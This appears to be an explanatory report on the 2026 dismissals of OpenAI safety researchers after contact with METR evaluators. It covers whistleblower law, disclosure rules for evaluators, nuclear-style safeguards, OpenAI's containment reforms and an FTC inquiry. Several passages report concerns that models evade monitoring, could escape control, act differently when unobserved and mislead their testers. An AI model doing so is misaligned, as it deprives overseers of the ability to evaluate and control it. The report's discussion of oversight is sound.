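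Korbak's conversations with METR probably had no legal protection, even though they were part of his job. Neither California's section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report, and Grassley's federal bill would not have protected them either. An employee who briefs an evaluator because her manager told her to may therefore have less protection than one who takes the same facts to the state attorney general.

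The researchers might have a stronger claim if they also raised their concerns inside OpenAI. Korbak had investigated why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. If he told a manager that this difficulty created a specific catastrophic danger covered by SB 53, such as a model escaping control, the act would probably protect that report. The same could apply to Balesni's discussions with executives. OpenAI could hardly argue that such warnings were ordinary safety work, because SB 53's special protections are for people who do safety work.

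Either man would have to show that his dismissal was connected to his report. To answer him, OpenAI would probably have to produce the policies and messages it has kept private.

Wang's work probably makes her a covered employee under SB 53 too, but opening an email does not count as reporting a danger. She would have to show that OpenAI used the email as an excuse to punish her for something the law protects. Her posts on X fall outside SB 53, but California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which the state's Supreme Court has interpreted to include supporting a cause. A public call to slow AI development might qualify. She would still have to show that it led to her dismissal, and all of these claims assume that California law applied to her and her colleagues.

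### What an employee can tell an evaluator

An evaluator needs the developer's staff to answer questions frankly. METR asked OpenAI's researchers how they had assembled the transcripts, and the answers helped it see what was missing. But a developer has good reason to control what its staff reveal, because evaluators work with several competing companies and a few facts about a new model's design could be very valuable to a rival. OpenAI even had METR remove part of one agent's name from the published report to protect intellectual property.

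Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer why a monitoring system missed an attack, and she can't answer properly without describing how an unreleased model works. The investigators may reach the wrong conclusion if she says too little, and she may lose her job if she says too much. If the company hasn't told her what she can disclose, it gets credit for cooperating while she takes most of the risk.

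This may explain why OpenAI called its policies clear while the researchers wrote that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". A general ban on sharing secrets can be clear without telling an employee which secrets the evaluator is supposed to have.

It would help if the developer and the evaluator agreed in writing, before an investigation starts, on what the evaluator may learn, and gave a copy to everyone who will speak to the evaluator. A list of permitted subjects would protect staff but could make the investigation too narrow, as critics said of METR's seven questions. Listing the forbidden subjects and allowing the rest would be better, because investigators could then follow an unexpected lead without making an employee guess whether she was allowed to help.

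Staff also need a named person who can quickly approve disclosures they are unsure about and record the decision. Korbak was a contact for METR, but that did not necessarily give him the authority to decide what to tell it. If somebody had approved his messages in writing, OpenAI and Korbak could settle much of their dispute by checking the record.

Evaluators could protect their sources by interviewing staff without managers present and leaving names out of their notes. That would not be enough at OpenAI, where METR spoke to only nine researchers in depth and the security team has reportedly used AI to trace leaks. The company would also have to promise not to look for the source of a remark. No developer would accept an unlimited promise, because an employee could use an audit as cover for passing secrets to a competitor. An independent reviewer could decide whether an employee made a disclosure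 in good faith before the company dismissed them for it.

Aviation has a useful rule for mistakes like Wang's. American pilots can confidentially report their own errors to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives its penalty if the error was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes quickly. If OpenAI punishes staff who report their own mistakes, others will learn not to report theirs.

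Legislators could add qualified evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. On 9 September, according to Lau and colleagues, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets up one for registering AI auditors. Certification could help legislators decide which evaluators to add, but it does not determine what an engineer may tell an evaluator.

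In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or limiting its work with METR. The research leader agreed with their recommendations in a memo, so the company should have little objection to putting the rules in writing.

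### David Robinson and the nuclear comparison

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this was no longer good enough as its models became more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but said the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

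Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup and slow, careful planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. David Parnas made a related argument about missile defence in 1985, when he said that fixing a system after it fails does not help if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said, less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in, that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

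The nuclear comparison is useful for the dispute over access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations its own inspectors at commercial power plants, without needing an invitation from the owner, and a federal law specifically protects nuclear workers who report safety problems. The comparison has limits, because engineers can calculate fairly well how a reactor will behave, while AI researchers often cannot predict what a new model will do. Extra layers of protection may also fail together if a capable model learns to get around all of them.

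### OpenAI's reforms and the federal inquiry

In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which described new controls on its most capable models. The company had resumed training on 1 October, the day the dismissals became public. Frontier training now ran without live internet access, and the strongest models continually tested the barriers meant to contain them. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

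These measures are closer to Robinson's layers of protection than to trial and error, and they address the weaknesses that the summer's incidents exposed. OpenAI also adopted safety cases, the subject Wang had worked on. If OpenAI lets them, outsiders could check some of the new controls quite easily, for instance by ordering an unannounced halt and timing the response. They would find it harder to judge a safety case without talking to the people who wrote it.

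The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, can investigate AI developers without their permission. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas were part of an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change the design of its models.

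The FTC can compare what a company told the public with what its documents show, and it can demand records that METR could only request. But it investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, so it may be able to do little about a danger that the company never misrepresented. It also lacks METR's experience in working out why an AI agent behaved as it did. An effective investigation of a serious incident would probably need both kinds of organisation.

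### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about their companies' unreleased models. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, says the report drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some staff thought these models might never be safe to release and suspected their leaders cared too much about winning the race. Some wanted to halt all training of new models, while others believed people would always be able to outsmart and control AI.

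The sources were particularly worried that models could mislead the people testing them. In September Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had raised a similar concern under his own name, writing that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and evaluators also need to see how a model behaves in ordinary use.

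Anthropic had just gone public. Amodei said shortly afterwards that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. His statement answers the accusation about motives but not the technical worry, because a model that can mislead its testers could make its developer confident too soon.

Two dozen interviews are many for a news report, but they do not show how common these fears are among the thousands of people at the two companies. People who want to slow down also have more reason to contact a reporter than people who are content. The sources had obvious reasons to stay anonymous so soon after the October dismissals, but readers therefore cannot judge what each of them was in a position to know. An evaluator with the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could interview the staff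 and test the models that worried them.
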